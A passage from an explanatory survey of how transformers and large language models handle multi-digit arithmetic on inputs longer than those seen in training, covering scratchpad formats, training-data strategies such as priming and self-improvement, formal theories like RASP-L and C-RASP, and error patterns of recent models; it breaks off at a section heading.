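Two years later, in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) got much better results by training on scratchpads in which each line copied the previous one with a few small changes. Turing programs are named after the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that changes one symbol at a time on a long tape.

In their scratchpad, a letter marks the digit to add next, with *a* standing for 0, *b* for 1 and so on up to *j* for 9. The brackets contain the carry and the answer so far.

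| Line | What it records |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | the sum |
| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13: write 3, carry 1 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6: write 6, carry 0 |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4: write 4, carry 0 |
| e+^(0,4463) | 4 and no second digit: write 4, carry 0 |
| 4463 | the answer |

With this layout, most of the work is copying. Alignment and carrying are easier because the digits to add are always the last ones left in each number, and the carry is written down for the next line.

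Hou and colleagues therefore used *Hard-ALiBi*, a position encoding designed for copying. It restricts some attention heads to the latest few symbols and gives the others access to all symbols but no position information. A transformer with 150 million weights, trained on numbers of up to 50 digits, got 98% of 100-digit sums right, though results on long sums varied considerably between the five random seeds. The best position encodings extrapolate further than this factor of 2, but the method is more general. It also reached 97% accuracy when multiplying 100-digit numbers by one-digit or three-digit numbers, again after training on up to 50 digits.

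The copying may have a weakness that random sums rarely expose. A network could copy a line by finding where the last few symbols it wrote occur in the previous line, then writing whatever comes next. In a number made entirely of 9s, those symbols would match in many places, and the network could copy the wrong number of 9s. If Hou and colleagues' network copies in this way, 999…9 + 1 would be hard for it even though each carry moves only one column.

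### Why the working becomes a length problem

A transformer can't erase or change a symbol that it has written. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter could write one digit on its pad and leave the rest alone, but this scratchpad has to repeat the remaining digits and the answer so far on every line. For two *n*-digit numbers, the lines for the columns contain

1.5n² + 6.5n characters

in the format shown above. That is about 4,100 characters for 50-digit numbers and 15,700 for 100-digit numbers. Doubling the length of the numbers makes the working almost four times as long.

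The scratchpad therefore replaces one kind of extrapolation with another. The network no longer has to carry across a long number in one step, but it has to write far more text than it did in training and copy from further back. It also has more chances to make a mistake. If any wrong character makes the answer wrong and errors are independent, 98% accuracy at 100 digits requires an error rate of about one in 800,000 characters or lower.

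Hou and colleagues limited the network's input to the latest 500 symbols in both training and testing, so the total working could grow without making the input longer than in training. This window is enough for 100-digit sums, where the longest line has about 200 characters. But at a little under 250 digits, a line becomes so long that the symbol the network needs to copy falls outside the window.

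Another way to keep the text short is to write a summary from time to time and discard everything before it. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, prove that transformers with written working can imitate any Turing machine up to a chosen limit on its running time. The network's depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of that limit. With summaries, they grow instead with the logarithm of the machine's memory use, and the memory use can be much smaller than the running time.

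These results are also about what is expressible, and Brösamle and Eckstein say they are "not learnability guarantees". To test what networks learn in training, they taught small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by trying possibilities and backtracking. Networks that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while networks of the same size without summaries failed once the working passed a certain length. Larger networks did better with long working, but using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers inside the network made almost no difference.

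## Same network, different training data

Position coupling, Abacus embeddings and looped layers all change the network. If the training data were the main cause of failures on long sums, changing only the examples should fix the problem. Several groups have tried this, often with success, but their new examples were usually long in some way themselves.

### Fifty long multiplications

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to 5 digits. The networks gave all the digits of the answer at once, in the usual order. With absolute position encoding, they got at most 3.1% of 6-digit sums right and none of the 10-digit ones. With relative encoding, which records how far apart two symbols are, the best networks got 98.3% of 15-digit sums right, an extrapolation factor of 3. At 20 digits, the best score in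 the same comparison was 21.3%.

Networks with absolute encoding failed at 6 digits even when the task was to add each column and ignore carries (so that 99 and 35 give 24), so carries were not their main problem. They usually got the first five digits of a longer answer right and the rest wrong, as expected from Marcus's argument about untrained columns.

Relative encoding did not help with multiplication. Networks trained to multiply numbers of up to 5 digits by numbers of up to 3 digits were almost perfect at that length and got nothing right when the longer number had 6 digits. Jelassi and colleagues then kept the network and changed the data in two ways:

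- They fine-tuned a trained network on products of 35-digit and 3-digit numbers. This took about 1,000 examples, and the network lost its ability to multiply 5-digit numbers.
- They made 50 of the 5,000 training examples 35 digits long from the start, which they call *priming*. The network reached nearly 100% at both lengths.

At least 25 long examples were needed, though 10 were enough for 6-digit numbers. The number needed grew more slowly than the training set, from 30 for a set of 1,000 to 70 for 10,000 and 100 for 100,000.

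The figure of 50 somewhat understates how much the network trained on long examples. It went through the training set about 1,500 times before it mastered the long products, so it processed about 75,000 long examples. The program also drew new 3-digit multipliers during training, so the 50 examples may be 50 long numbers, each multiplied by many different short ones.

Priming is not length generalisation as defined at the start, because the training data includes the test length. Lee and colleagues, in their 2025 work on self-improving transformers, likewise call it "not strictly out-of-distribution". A stronger reason for doubt is that priming with 35-digit numbers taught the network to multiply 35-digit numbers but no other new length. Priming with even lengths taught it only even lengths. Jelassi and colleagues had to include examples of every length from 6 to 35, 500 in all, to cover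 that range.

The layout of the numbers may be part of the problem. Each number started at the left and blank symbols filled the space after it, so the units digit was in fifth place in a 5-digit number and in thirty-fifth place in a 35-digit one. A network could learn each length as a separate arrangement.

Still, the network can't have learned to multiply long numbers from the long examples alone. Jelassi and colleagues say that 500 examples would be far too few, and their fine-tuning experiment needed 1,000 for a single length even though the network was already trained. Priming seems to adapt a skill to a new length with few examples, one length at a time.

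### Sums that the network labels itself

Priming requires correct answers to long problems. In self-improvement, the network supplies its own. Lee and colleagues used a small standard transformer with no position encoding, and wrote all numbers with the units first:

1. They trained the network on 2 million correctly answered sums of 1 to 16 digits.
2. The network answered 50,000 new sums that were one digit longer.
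3. They trained it further on all the sums so far, treating its own answers as correct. Half of this training used the newest sums.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 with one more digit each time.

The network eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody gave it correct answers for numbers longer than 16 digits. At this pace, reaching 100 digits takes about 84 rounds.

The method depends on the network being almost always right one digit beyond its training range. When numbers and answers were written in the usual order and training started from 10 digits, the network was not accurate enough, and performance collapsed after a few rounds. Lee and colleagues use the term *error avalanche* for this process, in which wrong answers at one length make the network less accurate at the next.

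They used two filters to prevent it, neither of which needs the correct answers. Wrong answers to long problems are often too short, so the first filter discards any answer much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. After 60 rounds with this filter, the network went from 10 digits to more than 98% accuracy at 70 digits in the usual order. The second filter is a vote among five networks trained with different seeds, which keeps an answer only if at least four agree.

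Voting mattered most for multiplication, where the networks wrote out their working. On products of 5-digit and 6-digit numbers, single networks were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both filters, networks that started with 5-digit multiplication could multiply two 9-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds. A faster schedule reached 10 digits in 19 rounds, but it chose the next lengths by checking accuracy on test problems, so it made some use of correct answers.

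The kind of error matters as well as the number. In one test, Lee and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the answers at a new length with random numbers of the right length, and the network still did well. Errors like the network's own, such as a dropped digit or a digit off by one, did more damage. This makes sense because random errors don't follow any rule, whereas consistent errors amount to a wrong rule that the network can learn. The network also memorised its mistakes. Its accuracy on the 19-digit sums it had answered wrongly fell further in later rounds.

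In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a harder schedule. Their network, of about the same size, started with sums of 3 to 7 digits, written in the usual order, and each of eight rounds added two digits, up to 23. Training on its own answers to whole sums brought little or no improvement. The network did much better when it answered long sums in pieces. For 613,334,355 + 889,450,024, for example, it added 6133 + 8894 and 34355 + 50024. A program then joined the results, 15027 and 84379, to make 1,502,784,379. Training on these joined answers extended the network's range well beyond 7 digits.

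Joining fails when a carry crosses the cut. If 1160 + 2245 is cut in the middle, the pieces add up to 33 and 105, which join to make 33,105 instead of 3,405. With such errors in the training data, the network improved at first and then got worse. Shin and colleagues therefore discarded every sum with a carry across the cut, which they could detect from the length of the partial answers. The network trained on the remaining sums could still solve test sums in which a carry crossed the boundary between blocks. Its training data had carries only inside the blocks, so it had probably learned to carry the same way in every column.

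The procedure also gives the network some help that Lee and colleagues' method does not. Cutting a sum into blocks and joining the results is correct only because of place value, and the researchers wrote that step themselves.

### Borrowing length from another task

Long examples of a related task can also help a network add longer numbers. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained some transformers only on sums of up to 16 digits, and these failed on longer sums. (This is a different group from the Cai and colleagues who made the Neural Programmer-Interpreter recursive.) When the training also included subtraction at up to 32 digits, the best networks could add 32-digit numbers too.

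A control experiment tested whether long inputs of any kind would help the network add longer numbers. The other task had the same format as addition, but the network only had to copy the first number. This did not help, so familiarity with long rows of symbols can't explain the result.

Another pair of tasks worked as well, but it contained more of the answer than it might seem. One task was to add each column without carrying, and the other was to mark the places that receive a carry. Here is the example that Cai and colleagues give, with the units first:

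| Task | Output for 82050465 + 23782955 |
|---|---|
| Column sums without carries | 057323100 |
| Places that receive a carry | 010010111 |
| Addition | 067333211 |

Adding the first two outputs digit by digit, again without carrying, gives the third. The network had therefore been trained on both halves of addition at 32 digits, and only had to combine them at that length for the first time. The result with subtraction is more impressive because subtraction uses borrowing instead of carrying, although its digits line up in the same way.

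The transfer was unreliable. Networks with different seeds gave noticeably different results, and accuracy between 17 and 32 digits rose and fell during training. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits. The extrapolation factor is 2 if only the sums count as training data, but close to 1 if the related task counts too.

### Training on single columns

The smallest network in this group of experiments produced the longest sums. Patriota (2024), in *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer*, trained a two-layer transformer on two kinds of specially constructed example. The first is a pair of digits and their total, so 69 stands for 6 + 9 and the answer is 15. The second also includes the total from the previous column. For 79 + 14, the units make 13, so the next input is 13C71 and the answer is 9, which is 7 + 1 plus the carry indicated by the two-digit total before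 the C.

To add long numbers, an ordinary computer program feeds the network one column at a time, starting with the units, along with the network's previous output. The program forms the answer from the last digit of each output. The system got more than 1,000 sums right with numbers of up to 1,000 digits, and a few with numbers of up to 300,000 digits.

The network receives at most five symbols at a time, in both training and testing, so it never has to handle a longer input. There are 100 possible inputs of the first kind and about 2,000 of the second, so training could cover practically all of them. The network learns the table for a single column, as in DeepProbLog, while the outside program lines up the digits and repeats the step. Patriota replies, correctly, that people also add long numbers a column at a time. But a person who knows the method also knows to move on to the next column,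 whereas here the outside program does that for the network.

### How many examples the transformers needed

A network may process the same example many times, so where possible the table gives both the number of distinct examples and the total number processed. The total is the number of training steps or passes multiplied by the number of examples in each one.

| Experiment | Examples with correct answers | Examples processed | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers handled well |
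|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with relative positions (Jelassi and colleagues) | sums built from 5,000 first numbers and freshly drawn second numbers | 75 million | 5 digits | 15 digits |
| Primed multiplication (Jelassi and colleagues) | 5,000, including 50 long ones | about 7.5 million | 35 digits | 35 digits |
| Self-improvement, units first (Lee and colleagues) | 2 million, plus about 4.2 million that the network answered | about 140 million | 16 digits with correct answers | 100 digits |
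| Addition with subtraction (Cai and colleagues) | about 20 million, half of them sums | about 20 million | 16 digits for sums, 32 for subtraction | 32 digits |

In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained a small transformer on 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits. Its accuracy levelled off at just over 85% when the answers were written in the usual order. A random sample contains hardly any one-digit numbers, so the researchers then included all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and roughly equal numbers of sums with zero, one, two and three carries. This raised accuracy, but only for numbers of the lengths used in training.

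These transformers do need many examples, as is usually claimed of neural networks. DeepLog needed one pair of words, though it was learning to reverse words rather than to add. The recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which is also a neural network, needed 200 traces. The gap between neural and logic-based systems is smaller when both receive the same help. DeepProbLog needed 512 sums to learn the column table, and Patriota's network had about 2,100 different inputs to learn, though Patriota does not report how many times training went through them. Transformers probably need much of their data to learn which digits belong together and how to repeat a step.

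### Does needing longer data mean the rule is missing?

Someone who blames the architecture could reply to these experiments that a learner has not learned the rule if it needs longer training examples to handle longer inputs. A child who has learned column addition doesn't need to practise on 35-digit numbers before adding them.

The priming results fit this reply very well. A network that multiplies 34-digit numbers but not 33-digit ones has not learned multiplication in the ordinary sense. The networks that learned to add longer numbers by also training on subtraction succeeded only up to the length of the subtraction problems, and Neural GPUs trained on carries of 20 steps usually failed on carries of 30. Lee and colleagues similarly concluded in 2023 that their own networks had learned a "mapping function constrained to trained digit lengths".

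However, the reply is too strong as a general principle. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) trained networks to decide whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. A string of fewer than 15 letters cannot, so a learner that saw only shorter strings would find that the answer was always no, however many it saw. Henry and colleagues found that a few long strings can help more than many short ones, even with the same total number of symbols. The same limit applies to logic-based learners. DeepLog, for example, could not have found its loop from the pair "a" and "A".

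Shaw and colleagues showed with their program that sums of up to three digits can use every rule that longer sums need, so a learner with a suitable bias could learn addition from these alone. If a transformer needs 16-digit sums, that is because its bias allows too many wrong rules, and longer examples are one way to eliminate them.

Self-improvement is the hardest case for the reply to explain. The network was given correct answers only for sums of up to 16 digits, so its ability to add 100-digit numbers had to come from those answers and its inductive bias. The new sums provided practice at longer lengths but no outside information about the answers. As the rounds went on, the network could also handle numbers further beyond its latest training length, which would be surprising if it were learning each length separately. But a network that had fully learned the rule at 16 digits would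 not have needed 84 more rounds. The network seems to have learned a correct but fragile procedure from short sums and made it more robust through practice.

The effect of the data also depends on the architecture. Jelassi and colleagues could prime networks that use absolute positions, but these needed about 500 long examples instead of 50. Cai and colleagues found that the ability to handle longer inputs transferred better between tasks with rotary position encoding than with no position encoding. Kazemnejad and colleagues had found that networks trained on one task at a time handled longer inputs better with no position encoding than with rotary. The better encoding for long inputs may therefore depend on what else is in the training data.

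In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) varied both the network and the training data, but tested only new three-digit sums, not longer ones. When trained on 4,000 of the million possible sums, an ordinary transformer got 1% of the others right. A transformer with an adjustable *attention mask*, which initially discouraged it from combining digits from unrelated columns, got 60%. More data helped both. They also built the same pattern into the starting weights that control attention, without a mask. Those networks scored only 1–2%, probably because training overwrote the pattern before it could help much.

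## Theories that predict which tasks extend to longer inputs

Transformers often learn to count or sort longer inputs than they trained on, but they fail at addition unless researchers change the format, the network or the data. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably handle longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a programming language that offers only operations a transformer can perform easily, so a short program corresponds to a simple arrangement of the weights.

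The training examples also have to be varied enough to rule out even shorter programs that fit them but fail on longer inputs. Otherwise, the transformer will probably fail on those inputs too. The conjecture assumes that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training set. Zhou and colleagues use this assumption to predict results, and they don't claim that a trained network's weights resemble the program.

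### Sorting in one line

RASP-L can sort a list of different numbers with one line, which gives the next number to write:

```
next(x) = kqv(keys=x, queries=x, values=x, test=greater_than, combine=min)
```

The function *kqv* imitates one attention layer. It compares the current symbol with every symbol so far, keeps those that are greater, and returns the smallest of them. Suppose the list is 4, 12, 3, 7, followed by a separator that counts as lower than any number. All four numbers are greater than the separator, so the program writes the smallest, 3. It then writes 4, the smallest number greater than 3, followed by 7 and 12. The code doesn't depend on how many numbers there are, so it works for four or four hundred.

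RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or move one place forwards or back, but it can't add two positions or halve one. Zhou and colleagues doubt that position encodings learned on inputs of 20 symbols would support such arithmetic on inputs of 50.

### Why ordinary addition is hard to write

The schoolbook program breaks these rules by halving the length of the input to find where the second number starts, working backwards from the units, looping over the columns, and looking up digits at positions it has calculated. Zhou and colleagues could not write a simple RASP-L program for addition in the usual format, though they did not prove that none exists.

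With index hints, the program can search for a matching label instead of doing arithmetic on positions. If the answer also starts with the units digit, the program needs only three lines to work out the carry from the previous column.

With the answer in the usual order, finding the carry takes ten lines. In 2346 + 3656, for example, the column totals from left to right are 5, 9, 9 and 12. The program numbers each column by counting the totals other than 9 up to and including that column, which gives 1, 1, 1 and 2. The column with 12 produces a carry and is numbered 2, so the carry passes through the two 9s and ends at the first column numbered 1, which is the one with 5. The answer is 6002. This method works over any distance without a loop, but the program is longer, so the conjecture predicts that it will be harder for transformers to learn. The results of the worst-case carry tests described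 earlier fit this prediction.

### Tests of the conjecture

Zhou and colleagues trained standard transformers on seven tasks, usually with 20 random seeds for each setting.

| Task | Simple RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | nearly perfect at length 150 after training on up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training on only up to 10 |
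| Copy a row with no repeated symbols | yes | perfect at length 50 after training on up to 40 |
| Sort | yes | strong at length 50 after training on up to 35 |
| Copy a row made of two symbols | none found | failed |
| Add | none found | no better than chance 5 or more symbols beyond training |
| Parity | none found | no better than chance 5 or more symbols beyond training |

This is a good match, but many of these successes and failures were already known when Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L, and they admit that some of its restrictions may seem contrived. Their attempts to change how well networks handle longer inputs are better evidence. For parity, they designed written working that labels each 1 and records whether the count so far is odd or even, so that every step has a short program. All networks trained on strings of up to 40 bits then got 50-bit strings right. Another kind of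 working, which gave the last digit of the number of 1s, still required the network to add up the whole string at once and did not help with longer strings. For finding the most frequent symbol, written working made the results worse, as the conjecture predicts when the working needs a longer program than the task.

Another experiment, similar to Marcus's test with even and odd numbers, required a network to decide whether all 20 bits of a string were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so a network could have ignored them. When Zhou and colleagues put a 0 among those five, the transformer still got every string right. In RASP-L, searching the whole string for a 0 takes one line, and leaving out the last five bits would complicate the program. Zhou and colleagues note that plain networks without attention do not show this result. Marcus was therefore right that architecture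 affects what a network does with an input that never varied in training, but here the architecture led the network to the rule that people would choose.

The conjecture doesn't predict how far a network will extend. Finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable, so it is also hard to know beforehand whether the data is varied enough. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that the existence of a short program doesn't make it easy to learn, because while a small transformer might find one by chance, a large transformer with random starting weights would mix many computations together.

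### C-RASP and an idealised learner

Zhou and colleagues did not fully define RASP-L, so it is hard to prove that no RASP-L program solves a given task. Huang, Yang and colleagues used a more precisely defined language, C-RASP, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. A C-RASP program counts how many positions so far meet some condition, then adds, subtracts or compares the counts. To test whether a string contains more *a*s than *b*s, for example, it counts both and compares the totals. It can also look back a fixed distance or pick out positions at regular intervals.

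Huang and colleagues then describe an idealised learner:

1. For some length *n*, it sees the correct output for every possible input of up to n/2 symbols.
2. It considers only transformers that reproduce all these outputs and treat position in the same way wherever the input starts.
3. It gives each one a complexity score, which rises with the number of layers, the size of the weights, the precision of the numbers and the strength of attention between positions. It picks one whose score is within 1/n of the lowest possible.
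4. It repeats this with a larger *n*.

If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every large enough *n*, the learner chooses an algorithm that is correct up to length *n* after seeing examples only up to half that length. The proof works by eliminating the wrong algorithms. The correct solution has a fixed score, so the learner never needs to accept a much higher one, and only finitely many different algorithms score low enough to be chosen. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once the examples reach that length. The theorem doesn't specify how large *n* has to be.

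This guarantee does not cover addition of *n*-digit numbers. Huang and colleagues show this by splitting the input in half and working out how much information about the first half is needed to process the second. The programs covered by the theorem can pass on at most a constant times log *n* bits, because a count up to *n* takes only about log *n* bits to write down. Addition requires every digit of the first number, or about 3.3 bits per digit, which exceeds that limit for long enough numbers. The argument applies even without carries, as in 653 + 000, where the network only has to copy the first number, so it supports the view that finding the right digits is a large part of the difficulty.

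Carries are a separate problem for C-RASP. Huang and colleagues tested transformers on 17 simple languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers succeeded on the 13 and failed on the four. One of the four consists of strings whose last symbol, ignoring any *e*s, is a *b*. Working out a carry is the same problem. If *b* stands for a column that generates a carry, *a* for one that stops it and *e* for one that passes it on, then the last column that isn't an *e*, reading from the units leftwards, decides whether there is a carry. So C-RASP can't work out a long carry in one step, even if the digits are already paired up. Writing the units first avoids this.

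RASP-L's library, by contrast, includes a function that finds the last occurrence of a symbol, so the earlier conjecture seems to class this language as easy. The transformers failed on it, which favours C-RASP. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* later made C-RASP easier to use for predictions. It gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can express a given task, provided that a machine with a fixed number of states can do the task. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that transformers can in principle express all the tasks in Zhou and colleagues' study, so expressiveness alone can't explain why they fail on some of those tasks at longer lengths.

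C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols, whereas index hints need new labels as the numbers get longer. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied a version with an unlimited supply of labels, which a program can only compare with one another. They prove that an idealised learner with such labels can learn to simulate any Turing machine through written working and remain correct on longer runs. The working records each change to a symbol, so the network can find the current value by comparing counts instead of finding the latest entry. Without unlimited labels, written working guarantees correct extension to longer inputs only for problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. Addition is one of those problems, so this limit doesn't rule it out, but the proof gives a theoretical reason why index hints help.

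### How long the training examples must be

The theorem for the idealised learner guarantees success eventually, which is of little practical use if "eventually" means strings of a billion symbols. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first bounds for transformers. They considered two one-layer networks whose outputs differ by at most ε on every string of up to *N* symbols. The outputs stay almost as close on all longer strings if *N* is, up to a constant factor, at least the larger of

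2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε²

Here *p* is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, *L* measures the size of the weights, Δ is the interval at which position encodings repeat, *S* is the number of different symbols, and τ is how far back the network can use exact distances. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the second expression by 64.

The proof replaces each long string with a short one on which each network gives nearly the same output. If the outputs depend only on the share of each symbol, for example, then a string of 600 *a*s and 400 *b*s gives the same output as one of 3 *a*s and 2 *b*s. Two networks that agree on the short string must therefore agree on the long one. In experiments, the error levelled off as test strings got longer, and at a lower value when the training strings were longer. For some two-layer networks, Izzo and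 colleagues also prove a bound that can grow exponentially with the size of the first-layer weights.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no such formula can exist for C-RASP in general. If a computer could calculate, from the size of two programs, a length by which any difference between them must appear, it could check whether they ever differ by trying all strings up to that length. But a C-RASP program can be written to accept a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve a given set of whole-number equations. Comparing this program with one that rejects every string would reveal whether the equations have a solution, and no algorithm can decide that for all equations. The result holds even for programs with two layers. It doesn't contradict Izzo and colleagues' two-layer bound, because their networks' internal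 functions can change only gradually, which seems to prevent the networks from imitating C-RASP.

Yang and colleagues did find a bound on how long training inputs must be for *fixed-precision* transformers, which round every number to a fixed number of bits, including inside attention. The required length is at most exponential in the network's size and precision, and in the worst case it is exponential. For example, a one-layer network with *p* bits of precision can test whether a string contains at least 2ᵖ *a*s. With 16 bits, the threshold is 65,536 *a*s, so on all shorter strings the network gives the same answers as one that always answers no. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a polynomial bound by measuring strings in compressed form, where a long run of repeated symbols counts as short.

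Henry and colleagues give a more detailed version for fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. If two of these networks agree on every string of up to *C* symbols, they agree on all strings. This is because each network works like a machine that can never return to a state it has left. Henry and colleagues combine the two networks into one machine of this type, with a special state that it enters once the outputs have differed. If a long string leads to that state, deleting every symbol that didn't change the machine's state gives a shorter string that also leads there. So *C* only has to be as large as the longest possible series of state changes.

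Unfortunately, *C* can be enormous. Henry and colleagues take the smaller of two estimates:

C₀ = r × (LₛDₛF^(hₛ+1) + LₜDₜF^(hₜ+1)) + 1

C₁ = the number of ways to choose S items from rLₛ + S

The subscript *s* marks the network that is learning, and *t* marks the one that already computes the right answer. *L* is the number of layers, *D* is how many numbers the network stores for each symbol, *h* is how many of those numbers each attention head handles, *F* is how many values a number can take, *S* is the number of different symbols, and *r* is a constant that depends on the rounding. If the numbers are 16-bit and each head handles 64 of them, the power of *F* alone is about 10³¹³. The other estimate is lower, but even if *r* were 1, a six-layer network reading ten digits, a plus sign and an equals sign would have a *C* of 18,564. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are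 too large for realistic predictions.

The theory is more useful for comparing training sets. A random string that is too short to take the combined machine through all its moves could miss a difference. With two symbols and C = 10, the theory guarantees that at least 1 in 1,024 random strings of length 10 will take the machine through all its moves, as will at least about 59% of strings of length 20. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 600. In experiments with ordinary gradient-based training, more complex tasks needed longer strings and more of them, as predicted, while the size of the trained network made little difference.

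These bounds don't establish how long training sums must be, because they cover only types of network that cannot add numbers of every length in the ordinary format. They also describe the hardest tasks for a network of a given size. Addition could be much easier, since Shaw and colleagues' hand-written program for it needs only rules that three-digit sums already use.

### What gradient descent has not been proved to do

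Most of the guarantees assume that the learner sees every string up to some length, fits them all perfectly and then picks the simplest model that fits. Nobody has proved that gradient descent does this. Huang and colleagues note that their complexity score is not part of standard training, although random starting weights usually keep one part of the score, the attention between distant positions, small. Henry and colleagues also analyse a learner that tries random weights until it finds some that fit. This learner favours rules that many settings of the weights produce. It may be closer to what gradient descent does, but they call it an imperfect stand-in.

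The earlier experiments give good reasons for caution. The networks trained on addition varied more with the random seed than a learner that always picked the simplest rule would. Shaw and colleagues' parity results also suggest that, if training does prefer simple programs, the number of layers may matter more than the number of rules.

Yang and colleagues argue that their negative results still apply in practice, because if a learner needs extremely long strings even with perfect optimisation and every possible example, gradient descent on limited data should not do better. This is reasonable for the hardest tasks, but it doesn't show that any particular task is hard. The positive results are less secure, because they depend on the learner finding the right model, and gradient descent may find a different one.

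### The same preference in ILP

ILP systems are often biased toward short programs too, but their bias is explicit. Metagol tries shorter programs first, using operations and metarules that the user can read and change. If it finds a program, the user knows that no shorter one built from those operations and metarules fits the examples. Muggleton's analysis of learning from one example also favors small programs. A transformer's bias comes from its architecture and training method, and researchers have to infer it from experiments.

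The length of a program depends heavily on the language. Sorting takes one line in RASP-L, because attention can compare a symbol with all the others at once, but it takes several rules in a basic logic program. Addition with a ready-made column table takes two rules in Prolog, where recursion needs little code, whereas RASP-L has no recursion or loops. A preference for short programs therefore leads the two kinds of learner towards different rules, even when they are given the same examples. It can also make both fail on new lengths. A logic-based learner meant to find a word's last letter may return the fifth letter of every word if its only example is "logic", and a transformer whose examples all have one length may learn a rule that works only for that length.

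### Architecture and data together

According to these theories, the architecture determines which programs are short, and the training data has to rule out the short programs that are wrong. If no suitable program exists, more examples in the same format shouldn't help, and researchers have to change the format, as index hints do, or the network. Fan and colleagues changed the network by looping it, which in effect adds a loop to RASP-L. They wrote programs for addition, parity and copying in the extended language. Marcus's explanation fits these cases, because ordinary transformers seem to lack an operation that the task needs.

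If a suitable program exists, whether a network extends to longer inputs can depend on how varied its training data is. Zhou and colleagues' networks extended to much longer counting problems when their training examples had many different lengths, but not at all when every example had the same length. The same lack of variety probably limited Shintani's transformer on addition.

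## Large language models on long sums and single examples

The networks described so far learned arithmetic from scratch, using examples that researchers chose. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of writing, a stage called *pretraining*. That writing contains sums, explanations of carrying and programs that add. Outsiders don't know the length of its longest sum, so they can't calculate an extrapolation factor for these models. Tests can only show the length at which a model starts to make mistakes, which depends heavily on whether the model answers at once, reasons in writing first or runs a program.

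### Answering at once

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 100 random sums for each number length from 1 to 100 digits, with the instruction "Write just the answer." All six became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from 2025, so the scores are for an older generation. The instruction kept the models from showing their working in the reply, but they could still reason in hidden text first.

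Two kinds of mistake were especially common. In a *misalignment error*, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places. In a *close carry error*, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to only 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together they account for about 63% of the wrong answers from GPT-5, 88% of those from Claude Opus 4.1 and 92% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small transformers also had trouble lining up digits and carrying.

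Some of the misalignment seems to come from *tokens*, the chunks in which a language model reads text. GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, which leaves one or two digits over at the end unless the number's length is a multiple of three. It was more accurate at those lengths. Position numbers based on place value might help, but Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, points out that methods such as Abacus embeddings usually have to be in place before pretraining.

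Researchers disagree about how errors build up. Bie and colleagues found that errors on close carries look largely independent of one another. If so, a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability *p* will get a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A typical 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries, so a model with a 2% error rate per close carry would get 74% of such sums right.

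Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, reject independent errors. (They are not the Hou and colleagues who designed Turing Programs.) They tested models without tools on addition and two other repetitive tasks. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then fell faster than any constant error rate allows, in all 19 combinations of model and task. They describe the fall with

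accuracy = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

where *N* is the length, β₀ is a basic error rate and α measures how much errors build up. With α = 1 the errors would be independent, but the fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10. Other curves with a similar drop fitted about as well.

The two findings may be compatible. Bie and colleagues checked independence only in sums with exactly 15 close carries, so the error rate could be steady within a sum but higher in longer sums. Hou and colleagues also put ten problems into each prompt, so longer numbers meant a much longer reply.

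Multiplication is harder to do in one step. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) asked small models from several developers to work out 16,991 products and allowed only ten tokens for each answer, which left almost no room for working. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, got 66.6% right when neither number had more than two digits, but 26.5% when both had three. Gemma 4 E2B fell from 40% on two-digit numbers to 0.8% on three-digit by four-digit products.

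### Reasoning in writing

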